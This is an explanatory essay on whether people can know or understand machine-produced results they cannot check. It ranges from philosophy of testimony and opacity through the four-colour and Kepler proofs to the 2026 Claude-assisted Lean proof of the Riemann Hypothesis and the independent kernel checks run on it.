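# Machine-made results that people cannot check: trust, understanding and the limits of verification

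## Knowing that something is true and understanding why

Computers now produce mathematical proofs, programs and scientific predictions that nobody has read in full. People still rely on many of them, usually because they have passed a test or an automated check. Mathematicians were already arguing over a computer-assisted proof in the 1970s, but today's AI systems have made such results longer and more common, and have given new urgency to the old philosophical question of what it takes to know something.

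In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and released it as roughly 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step of a proof. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in it a day later, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Mathematicians still had no conventional, readable explanation of the argument when Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* appeared. If the proof is correct, what have people gained from a result that nobody can read?

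People who accept a result they cannot check might have knowledge, justified trust or understanding. On the standard philosophical analysis, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she has good reasons for believing it. Trust is justified when those reasons concern the source, because it has been right before or somebody has tested it. Understanding is a grasp of why the result holds, and it shows in a person's ability to explain the result, adapt it and use it in a new case. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, distinguish the three with a thought experiment about an oracle that answers every question correctly and never explains itself. If people asked it for a vaccine, it would supply one that works. They would use the vaccine, and Heidari and Mohseni think they should, but nobody could explain why it works or continue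 the work without the oracle.

### Knowing on someone else's word

People routinely use results they have not checked, and the philosopher Hardwig (1985) builds an argument on this in *Epistemic Dependence*. Suppose a cancer researcher, A, has studied the evidence and concluded that laetrile, a supposed remedy, does not cure cancer. B has read none of the studies and could not judge them, but she has good reasons to think that A has done the necessary research. Hardwig holds that B can then rationally believe A's conclusion, and that she would do worse by insisting on thinking for herself, because her amateur inquiry would be cruder than A's. More contentiously, he claims that B's reasons are evidence about A and not about laetrile, and that the case against laetrile gets no stronger when B finds out that A has made it.

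Scientists are often in B's position. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then divided up the analysis and found 47 events of the kind they were looking for. Many of the authors could not have said where a given number in the article came from. Hardwig says that in such cases either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the community knows the result, and no single person does. He leaves the choice to the reader.

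Other philosophers have tried to preserve this dependence without the oddity. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects the claim that B has no evidence, which he thinks leads Hardwig into paradox. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, proposes a way for this kind of trust to ground knowledge. For machine-made results, though, a more important step in Hardwig's argument is his claim that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence.

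In the physics experiment, the chain of trust ended with people who had examined the pictures and made the measurements, even if nobody followed the whole. The chain behind the Riemann proof runs from the newspaper reader to the mathematicians, then to the people who ran the checker, and finally to the checker itself. The people who ran the checker have good reasons to trust it, but those reasons are about the checker, just as B's were about the cancer researcher. Since the chain doesn't end with anyone who has followed the argument, the proof does not meet Hardwig's condition, read strictly.

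One response is to relax the condition. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, discuss computational reliabilism, the view that researchers may believe what an algorithm produces if it is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can see inside it. Philosophers of science have long made the same point about microscopes. Doboszewski and Elder broadly agree, but they would trust opaque machine-learning methods only where other methods provide independent checks. This restriction matters because a record of success covers only the kinds of case it includes, and a system has no such record on cases that nobody can check by other means. A proof checker has less of this problem than a predictor, since it applies the same logical rules to a long proof as to a short one.

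Even a reliable machine is a different sort of source from a person. When a layman depends on a human expert, Heidari and Mohseni argue, someone in the community still understands the result. Colleagues can question her, contest what she says and hold her to account. If an AI system produces a result that no human understands, nobody fills that role. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and denies that generative AI systems have any internal place where claims can be "tested, withdrawn, or defended". That may be true of a text generator working alone, but it is a less serious problem when a separate proof checker tests the generator's steps. In either case, the system cannot yet be held to account as an expert can, though Heidari and Mohseni allow that future systems might come to answer for their claims as scientists do.

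In his paper, Hardwig says a layman may reasonably worry that an expert is biased or covering for a friend, but that this matters less among peers, who can test each other's arguments and expose the culprit. This suggests a further difference between human experts and machines, because when a result is beyond every human expert, all of them are laymen and none can test the machine's arguments as a peer would.

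### What understanding adds

Even if reliability is enough for people to fairly claim to know that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, many mathematicians would still be dissatisfied. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) quotes William Thurston at length on what people do when they first get hold of a computer. They print out, say, a table of the first 10,000 primes, and then discover that they wanted understanding rather than a list of answers.

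Avigad has a small example of the difference. Take 5, which is 2² + 1², and 13, which is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is again a sum of two squares: 7² + 4². The same goes for any two whole numbers of this kind, and school algebra proves it:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Multiplying out both sides shows that they are equal. This proves the theorem, but it doesn't seem to explain where the right-hand side came from.

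Another proof uses numbers of the form α = a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Swapping i for −i turns α into its conjugate, a − bi. Multiplying α by its conjugate gives a² + b², which is called the norm of α, or N(α), so every sum of two squares is a norm, and every norm is a sum of two squares. Because i and −i behave identically in addition and multiplication, the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates. It follows that N(αβ) = N(α)N(β), so the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares.

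Readers of either proof know that the result is true, but the proof with norms also lets them find a new result, one that multiplying out brackets would have given them no reason to look for. If the square root of −2 replaces i, the norm becomes a² + 2b², and the same reasoning shows that the product of two numbers of this form also has this form. For example, 3 is 1² + 2·1², 11 is 3² + 2·1², and their product, 33, is 1² + 2·4².

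Philosophers disagree about what understanding adds to knowledge. One common account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) links to Plato and Aristotle, treats it as a grasp of connections, such as what causes what or what depends on what. Avigad prefers to talk about abilities. A teacher who is asked what she means by saying that a student understands complex analysis will list the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply. He thinks a theory of mathematical understanding needs only a good account of abilities like these. Others suspect, against both accounts, that understanding adds nothing. Grimm's *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (2006) argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge, and his *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* discusses an old version of the idea, in which people move from knowing that an eclipse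 occurred to understanding why when they learn its cause.

The disagreement affects whether one person can give another understanding by telling her something. A traveller can pass on the time of the next train in a sentence, but a teacher who explains diabetes cannot be sure that her students will understand it as she does. Those who think understanding can be passed on this way point to easy cases. If you ask a colleague why he is late and he says "traffic", you understand. If they are right, a truthful machine could give a user with the necessary background at least a little understanding in a line of text. If understanding is an ability, the line of text is at best a start, since someone can accept an explanation on trust with only a dim idea of how the reason connects to what it explains.

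Both camps can accept testing a person's understanding by seeing whether she can explain the result, adapt it and apply it to a new case. Asking her whether she understands is no substitute, because she may be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that psychologists have found people often believe they understand how a bicycle's pedals drive it forward when they are badly wrong.

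Understanding a result also differs from auditing it, which means examining the result and its grounds closely enough to find its errors oneself. Avigad notes that mathematicians quite often verify a proof line by line and still feel that they have not fully understood it. Poincaré thought that most of them want to know why the steps come in one order and not another. Hermann Weyl was harsher about mathematics as a set of formal rules, writing in 1930 that "everything is a game, not knowledge" (quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, 2026). That seems too strong for a theorem whose statement people grasp and can use, though the rules alone do not supply understanding.

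For human mathematicians, knowing that a result is true and understanding why usually go together. A complete formal derivation is enormously long and a single mistake ruins it, so people can hardly become confident in a proof by checking every step of one. Avigad argues that they become confident by understanding the proof instead. But a proof checker gives people confidence whether or not anyone understands the proof.

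### Opacity, and what gets in the way of an audit

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) gives the definitions of opacity that later writers use. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to justifying its output. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Because opacity is defined relative to a person and a time, *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (San Pedro) concludes that it comes in degrees. The same process may be more opaque to one person than to another, and less opaque to the same person a year later. Beisbart suggests measuring opacity by how difficult people find it to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise.

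Humphreys acknowledged that scientists have always divided their labour so that nobody understands the whole. He accepted the parallel with simulations but said that the sources of the opacity are very different. When physicists divide up an experiment, each part has someone who can follow it. The computations in most simulations, he wrote, are so fast and complex that no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand them.

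That sentence combines obstacles that call for different remedies. One obstacle is length. Philosophers call a proof surveyable if a person can follow it from start to finish, and 17 million lines of code are not surveyable. But if length is the only obstacle, more readers can overcome it. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) estimates that reading all of Wikipedia would take one person 143 years of full-time work. A team of 143 could do it in a year, but no member would have read it all, so they would have to rely on one another, like Hardwig's physicists.

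Speed is a different problem, because unread text accumulates while people read. Someone who reads 240 words a minute for six hours a day (both figures are assumptions, and generous ones for technical material) covers 86,400 words a day. If a system writes a million words a day, 913,600 of them go unread. After 30 days the backlog is about 27.4 million words, which would take her another 317 days to clear even if the system stopped writing. Twelve such readers could read every word once, but an audit is slower than that, and if the system doubled its output, keeping up would take twenty-four readers.

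Doboszewski and Elder note that the team imaging black holes with a worldwide array of radio telescopes published its first picture in 2019, from 2017 data, and a picture from the 2018 data only in 2024. One proposed way to shorten these delays is machine learning, but it would add a step that people find harder to understand.

Adding more readers helps least when a result depends on unfamiliar concepts. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagines a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water and asks how its owner would ever find turbulence or temperature in the resulting mountain of computer tape. Physicists already have those concepts and know to look for them, but Humphreys adds that some simulations produce large-scale patterns for which people must invent new descriptions. A reader with every line of a result and unlimited time could still lack the concept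 needed to understand it. She would need a teacher or a translation, and possibly new theory.

### What "losing understanding" can mean

Critics of reliance on machines often warn that understanding will be lost, and the phrase covers situations that have little in common.

In the most literal case, people forget how to explain or do something after they hand it to a machine. Showing this requires comparing the same people, or the same profession, at two dates. Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that scientists constantly forget skills and science survives. Few researchers, for example, now compute by hand what their statistical software computes. They answer that the community, rather than each individual, has to keep every skill and pass it on to new members.

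People may also fail to gain understanding that they would otherwise have gained. A student who has a system write all her proofs never learns the material, so comparing her present and past abilities would not reveal the loss. She has to be compared with similar people who worked without the machine. The harm can spread well beyond the student. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns of a society with fewer people able to tell when a proof is incomplete, or when a formalization (a statement rewritten in a language that a computer can check) expresses a different question from the one intended. This forecast is plausible if learners do skip the work, which can be measured.

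A result that nobody can explain doesn't reduce understanding if nobody understood the matter before. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still learned from using it. Before November 2026 no one could say why the Riemann hypothesis was true, or even whether it was, so the proof displaced no existing understanding. But mathematicians will have missed understanding they would otherwise have gained if they would have reached a readable proof on their own, or if they now stop looking for one because the question seems closed. Nobody can detect that loss by inspecting the proof's 17 million lines, because it depends on what mathematicians do next.

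## The first proofs too long to read: the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

A puzzle about maps first made mathematicians decide what to do with a proof that nobody could check by hand. In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed to be enough for any map if countries with a common border must have different colours. (Countries that meet only at a point may share one.) Nobody could prove it until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois did so with computer calculations that no person could repeat. Quanta Magazine quotes Don Albers, who was in the room when Haken announced the result. He had expected a great ovation but heard "polite applause".

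### Kempe's idea and how Appel and Haken completed it

The strategy goes back to Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published a supposed proof in 1879. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. Four colours are then enough for every smaller map. Kempe correctly showed that such a map must contain a country with five or fewer neighbours. He then tried to show that it couldn't contain one, which would mean no such map exists.

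A country with three neighbours is easy to colour. We can merge it into one of them, colour the smaller map with four colours, and separate it again. Its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for the country itself. Four neighbours might use all four colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in order around the country. Kempe then followed the chain of red and green countries that starts at the red neighbour. If the chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it turns the red neighbour green and frees red. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, and swapping blue and yellow on one side of the chain frees a colour.

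With five neighbours, Kempe needed two swaps, and his proof failed because one swap can break up the chain that the other depends on. Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890. He couldn't repair the proof, but Wilson notes that Heawood saved enough of it to show five colours always suffice.

Appel and Haken replaced the troublesome single country with larger groups of countries, called configurations. They wanted a set of configurations that was *unavoidable*, so that every map under consideration contains at least one of them. Each configuration also had to be *reducible*, which means it cannot occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. If a set with both properties exists, no map needs five colours, which proves the theorem.

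They found their unavoidable set by a method called discharging, which Heinrich Heesch had invented. Draw a dot for each country and a line between each pair of neighbours, and give a dot with k lines a charge of 6 − k. If there are V dots and E lines, a formula of Euler's gives E = 3V − 6 for the maps in question. Each line has two ends, so the charges add up to

6V − 2E = 6V − 2(3V − 6) = 12

however large the map is. Kempe had already dealt with countries that have fewer than five neighbours, so only dots with five lines start out positive. Now move charge between dots by some fixed rule. The total is still 12, so at least one dot must end up positive, and the rule limits where that dot can be.

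Appel and Haken give a simple example, in which every five-line dot passes 1/5 of a unit to each neighbour that has seven or more lines. A five-line dot starts with a charge of 1, so it keeps some only if a neighbour has five or six lines. A six-line dot starts at 0 and receives nothing. A seven-line dot starts at −1 and becomes positive only if at least six of its neighbours are five-line dots, and two of those must then be joined to each other. An eight-line dot starts at −2 and can receive at most 8/5, and dots with more lines fall further short. Every such map therefore contains a five-line dot joined either to another five-line dot or to a six-line dot. These two configurations form an unavoidable set, but neither is reducible. Appel and Haken made some 500 changes to their own rule before every configuration in the resulting set was reducible.

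Appel and Haken did the final discharging by hand, working through about 10,000 neighbourhoods, and used the computer to test configurations for reducibility. Each configuration is surrounded by a ring of countries, and the program had to consider every way of colouring that ring. Womack's *The Crucial Role of Proof* (1993) gives 199,291 colourings for a ring of 14 countries. Each additional country multiplied the computing time by about four, and Appel and Haken calculated that a thousand rings of 18 would have taken more than 11 years. Their proof needed rings of at most 14. By their account it contained 1,482 reducible configurations, though *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) gives 1,476. The project used 1,200 hours on three computers.

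The journal's referees followed the discharging argument from the authors' notes, which takes a person a couple of months, and ran an independent program for the reducibility calculations. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reproduces Appel's later recollection that a Berkeley audience divided by age over the proof, with people over forty unable to believe that a computer proof was correct and those under forty unable to believe 700 pages of hand calculation.

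The younger group had a point. Paulson (2023) remarks in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of the work on the 10,000 neighbourhoods, and that nobody seemed bothered about errors there. In the 1980s an engineering student, Ulrich Schmidt, found an error in the discharging procedure, the half of the proof that people could read. Appel and Haken argued that it did not affect the result, and published a routine for correcting such errors.

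### Does an unread proof make mathematics empirical?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who accepts the four-colour theorem has to change the concept of proof. He held that traditional proofs are convincing, surveyable and can be translated into formal logic, and that Appel and Haken's proof is not surveyable. In Womack's account of the argument, no mathematician can work through the reducibility calculations, so mathematicians accept them because a computer reported success. That report is a good reason only if the machine and its program are reliable, which people learn from experience. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first theorem people knew partly from experience (*a posteriori*) rather than by reasoning alone (*a priori*).

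Tymoczko compared the computer to an imaginary Martian mathematician called Simon. Simon is such a genius that his colleagues accept his results even when he writes only that he has verified the proof but it is too long to give. They start to fill gaps in their own proofs with "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer works in the same way. People may have better evidence that the computer is reliable than that Simon is, but in both cases they lack a proof they can survey.

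Paul Teller, replying in 1980, accepted that nobody could survey the calculations but denied that this affects what a proof is. He argued that if a good mathematician writes a proof that a reader can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense. People want proofs to be surveyable so that they can check them, and a computer extends their means of checking, much as pencils and log tables did.

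This is a good answer to the claim that the concept of proof has changed, but a weaker one to Tymoczko's claim about knowledge, because a proof can be ordinary even if a printout is the only reason anyone has to believe it exists. Dag Prawitz, whose view Secco and Pereira describe, separates the two questions. He agrees with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only a posteriori, but adds that a computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a human's.

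Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, rejected a different premise, that traditional proofs depend on nothing outside themselves. They used one of Tymoczko's own examples of a priori knowledge, Gauss's way of adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The numbers 1 to 50 go in one row and 100 down to 51 underneath, so each of the 50 columns adds up to 101 and the total is 5,050. To be certain of that total, a person has to assume that the method is sound, that she has applied it properly, that she has made no arithmetic mistakes and that she has written down the answer she actually reached. She knows some of this only from experience, just as Appel and Haken did with their program.

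If Detlefsen and Luker are right, the four-colour proof was not a new kind of proof. Their view also makes much of ordinary mathematics partly empirical, which they accepted. Margarita Levin raised a related difficulty by imagining a proof whose calculations are divided among the whole population of China, so that no one could survey the result. If Tymoczko accepts this as a traditional proof, it is hard to see why he should treat a computer proof differently. If he rejects it, his objection does not depend on the use of computers.

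Tyler Burge's reply, in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), is the most ambitious, because he denies that relying on the computer requires a premise about its reliability. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma yesterday can use it today without first testing her memory and inferring that the lemma is probably true. She is entitled to rely on her memory unless she has reason to doubt it, and she reasons from the lemma itself. Burge thinks that people can rely on a computer in the same way. Appel and Haken's program went through the cases as they would have, only faster, so they relied on the reasoning it had carried out for them.

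The analogy is plausible for people who know exactly what a program does. It is less plausible for everyone else, and even the people who wrote a new program always have reason to doubt it, since programmers often make mistakes. Burge may be right that testing a program doesn't turn the theorem into an experimental finding. But somebody still has to remove the ordinary doubts about the program, and in 1976 that meant running both it and a second program. His argument also wouldn't cover a neural network that merely output the claim that every configuration was reducible, because nobody could say what reasoning had produced it.

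Part of the dispute comes from the word "survey". Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko sometimes uses it to mean checking every step and sometimes to mean taking in the proof as a whole, and they borrow the terms *local* and *global* surveyability for these senses. Appel and Haken's proof fails only the local test. Anyone who has followed the argument about charges can see why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would settle the question, even without checking a single ring. When mathematicians had only the code of the Riemann proof, they lacked this overview as well.

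### Shorter proofs and a formal one

In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof by the same method. It needs only 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, according to *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020). It still requires a computer, as Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (2014) say in *Reducibility in the Four-Color Theorem*. Their original article gave no proof of two lemmas and stated only that they had verified them by computer. They have since released the programs and data.

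Such a proof can also be simplified without shortening its list of configurations. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* uses 2,822 configurations, more than four times as many as the shorter list, so that a single, more basic kind of reducibility covers them all, though this takes more computing time. Neither approach explains why four colours should be enough. After his own team's simplification, Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was "not yet fully understood".

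Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, worried about whether the proofs were correct. Both combined text that people could check with code that they could not, he explains in *Formal Proof*. Running the code again gives little reassurance, because the most common cause of a computer error is a programmer's mistake, which will recur every time. In 2000 he set out to prove that part of the 1997 code was correct, using Coq (now Rocq), a proof assistant like Lean. He succeeded, but his specification, the exact statement of what the code was supposed to do, could itself have been wrong. The only way he saw to settle this was to formalize the whole theorem, text and code together, which he and his collaborators finished in 2005.

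Instead of writing out every case, they wrote a procedure that tests whether a configuration is reducible. A ring of 14 countries gives rise to about 20 million cases, and 137 of the 633 configurations have rings of that size. They proved in Coq that whenever the procedure returns "true", the configuration is reducible, so Coq then only had to run the procedure. Gonthier compares this to Poincaré's remark that one checks that 2 + 2 = 4 rather than proving it.

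They also learned some mathematics from the work. Because they had to make every step explicit, they looked for any symmetry or simplification that would save labour, and they found what Gonthier believes is a new way to define when a map can lie flat on a plane. He suggests that the most promising thing about formal proof may be that it compels people to understand why a proof works. In this case the people who wrote the formalization gained that understanding, while someone who merely runs Coq on the finished files learns only that the theorem is true.

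### Referees who ran out of energy

The referees could not confirm Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture by running a second program. In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Hales announced a proof in 1998, after his student Samuel Ferguson had completed one of the hardest cases. They had reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to about 5,000 local ones. To rule out every one that might have beaten Kepler's, they solved around 100,000 problems in linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under given constraints. The submission consisted of roughly 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

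The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. After about four years, he reported that they were "99% certain" the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees would not be able to do so later either, because they had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published the proof anyway in 2005.

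The figure of 99% was a judgement, not a calculation. The referees had found no error in what they checked, but they had not checked everything. That might have been enough for a scientific prediction, but Hales wanted the certainty that mathematicians expect of a theorem. In 2003 he had started Flyspeck, a project to formalize the whole proof, which he thought might take 20 years of work. His team finished in August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. One group of inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017), which describes the result, has 22 authors.

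Flyspeck removed the need for referees to check the calculations. People still had to make sure that the formal statement matched what Kepler had meant, but that is far less to read than three gigabytes of programs and data.

### Two hundred terabytes of cases

Hales's text contains a long geometrical argument that people can study, but a proof that Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced in 2016 consists almost entirely of cases. Their question was whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c²) is all one colour. Ronald Graham had offered $100 for an answer.

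The answer is no. You can do it for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not once you include 7,825. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour that many numbers, a figure with more than 2,300 digits, so a computer cannot try them all. Heule and his colleagues used symmetries and other shortcuts to reduce these to just under a trillion cases, which a supercomputer checked in about two days on 800 processors. The resulting proof took up 200 terabytes. If it were ordinary text, at six characters to a word, someone who read 86,400 words a day would need about a million years to read it.

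A separate program checked the proof, so there is little reason to doubt it. A person or a very simple program can verify half of the result fairly easily, by going through a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers and looking for triples of one colour. But the case-checking gives no hint of why the colouring fails at 7,825. People can grasp the strategy of the four-colour proof, but from this one they learn little more than that every attempt fails. There may be no better reason, and the 200-terabyte proof cannot settle whether there is one.

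### Errors in proofs that people could read

Human checking has a less impressive record than one might expect. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's short proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. Appel and Haken mention several later proofs of moderate length, none of which had survived expert scrutiny. Experts could at least scrutinise these proofs, however. Heawood found Kempe's error by reading the argument and thinking about it, which he could not have done with millions of lines of code.

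But somebody has to read the proof carefully. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, describes two of his own errors in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). One was in a paper from 1992–93. Several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used it in their work without noticing that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky found the mistake himself in 1999–2000, while giving lectures at which Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. He could not save the lemma as stated, but a weaker one was enough for all its applications, and he published the corrected argument in 2006.

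The other error lasted longer. Around 1990 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample. Simpson did not show where their proof had gone wrong, and Voevodsky continued to believe the proof was correct until 2013. He blamed the way mathematicians decide what to read closely. He said that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it looks like other arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail". By then he had begun to write his own proofs in Coq.

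## How a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was checked

Mathematicians could not check Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by closer reading, which Voevodsky had found lacking. They had to leave the checking to computers, which completed most of it within two days.

### The hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer in a fairly regular way as numbers get larger. A standard formula predicts that about 37.6 billion of the first trillion whole numbers are prime, and Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the formula's error as just 38,262. Mathematicians can find that error by counting the primes up to a trillion, but they cannot count forever, so they would like a proven limit on the error however large the numbers get.

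In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected this error to the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, its value is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler had already shown that the sum equals a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 1/2ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/3ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/5ˢ) × …

Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where a and b are real numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann Hypothesis is the claim that a = 1/2 at all of those other points, meaning that they lie on a single vertical line in the plane.

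Each of these zeros adds a kind of wave to the formula's error, and any zero off the line would add a larger one. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error for the first x numbers stays below (√x · ln x) / (8π) once x reaches 2,657 (ln is the natural logarithm). When x is a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million. The true error is far smaller, but the limit also applies when x is much too large for anyone to count the primes up to it.

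### What Alpöge released

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website, with 14 archive files of Lean code. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives the total as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude had "far outpaced me near the finish line". He released only the code because a written version would have been unreadable. He said in a footnote that it would be more than 250,000 pages long, though he later apologised for a joke about that figure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

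He also admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as writing that his account of them "might make zero sense", but that the Lean code should settle any doubt.

Reading that code at ten seconds a line would take about 48,260 hours, or 24 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. Working out whether a line follows from something thousands of files earlier would usually take longer than ten seconds.

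### How Lean checks a step

Lean treats a proposition as a type of data, and a proof as an item of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair, with a proof of A first and a proof of B second. To prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", you write a short program that takes such a pair and returns it in reverse order. Lean then checks that the first item returned is a proof of B and the second is a proof of A. It would reject a program that returned the pair unchanged, because the first item would be a proof of A instead of B. All Lean proofs are programs of this kind, however advanced the mathematics, though most are vastly longer.

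People and AI models rarely write out these programs in full. They use shorthand and commands that search for missing steps, and a large part of Lean, the elaborator, translates these into the basic logic. The kernel, a much smaller part, then checks the translation, so nobody has to trust the elaborator. Mario Carneiro, who has written an independent checker for Lean, called the kernel "a kind of backup plan" in case the elaborator has a bug (Lean Zulip, 2024).

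Nobody has to trust Claude either. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the kernel will reject any invalid proof that faulty automation produces. Claude may have made thousands of mistakes before the final version, but they don't undermine the proof if the kernel works properly.

### From compilation to independent checkers

On 12 November, eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists them. Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

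The communities around Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, answered all four in a joint statement on 21 November, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops the Lean language, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, meanwhile kept a public log of his own checks.

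Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error. Dozens of other people compiled the library and got the same export, a file that contains the finished proof in Lean's basic logic. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on an isolated, offline machine matched the export byte for byte. The file is more than 61.5 billion bytes long, or about 3,500 bytes for every line that Claude and Alpöge released. Even a person who read all 17 million lines would therefore see only a small part of what the kernel checks.

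A Lean file can compile without containing a valid proof, because its author can bypass the kernel. *AXLE* (2026), which describes an online service for checking Lean proofs, gives an example of a file that switches off the kernel's check and inserts a supposed proof of False, Lean's name for a contradiction. The service's own verification tool accepts the file. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so one more line would "prove" the Riemann Hypothesis or its negation.

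A replay closes this gap. A separate program reads the finished definitions and proofs from the compiled files and runs each one through the kernel, however it was first added. All of Alpöge's files passed, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). But as *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) points out in its account of a similar check, a replay uses the same kernel, so it can find steps that Lean skipped but not bugs in the kernel itself.

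A valid proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is worthless if it assumes the hypothesis as an axiom. Sutherland therefore checked which axioms the library's five main theorems depend on, and found only the three that Lean normally uses. One lets people treat equivalent propositions as equal, another lets them group related objects and treat each group as a single object, and the third is a form of the axiom of choice, which mathematicians use routinely. Lean also records any unfinished step as an extra axiom, so the same check would have revealed one.

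*Verifying deployed bytecode* reports that Lean's built-in command for listing axioms can miss those that enter through certain imported definitions, and its developers wrote a script to search every definition and theorem instead. Checkers that work directly from the export do not depend on the command.

Sutherland ran several of these checkers. Nanoda, a kernel written separately in Rust, accepted the whole export in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, using 80 parallel threads. Another checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Lean4lean, which is written in Lean, accepted all 175,187 files, although five first hit a limit on computing steps and had to be rerun with a higher limit. Techno-Science reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

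The accounts disagree about whether Lean's official kernel had checked the whole export. In their joint statement, the communities list it among the programs that had already done so. But according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Sutherland's own run of that kernel over the whole export had not finished on 22 November. Somebody else may have completed a run before then. Even if nobody had, the gap is small, because the official kernel had already accepted every file separately and other checkers had accepted the whole export.

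### Is it the right theorem?

A kernel can check a proof of a formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement correctly expresses the Riemann Hypothesis. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaborative project in Lean, warns that if a formal statement is flawed or misuses a definition, even a correct proof of it is mathematically meaningless. For example, if a file defined the zeta function as 1 everywhere, the function would have no zeros. It would then be trivially true that all its zeros lie on the critical line, and every checker would accept the proof.

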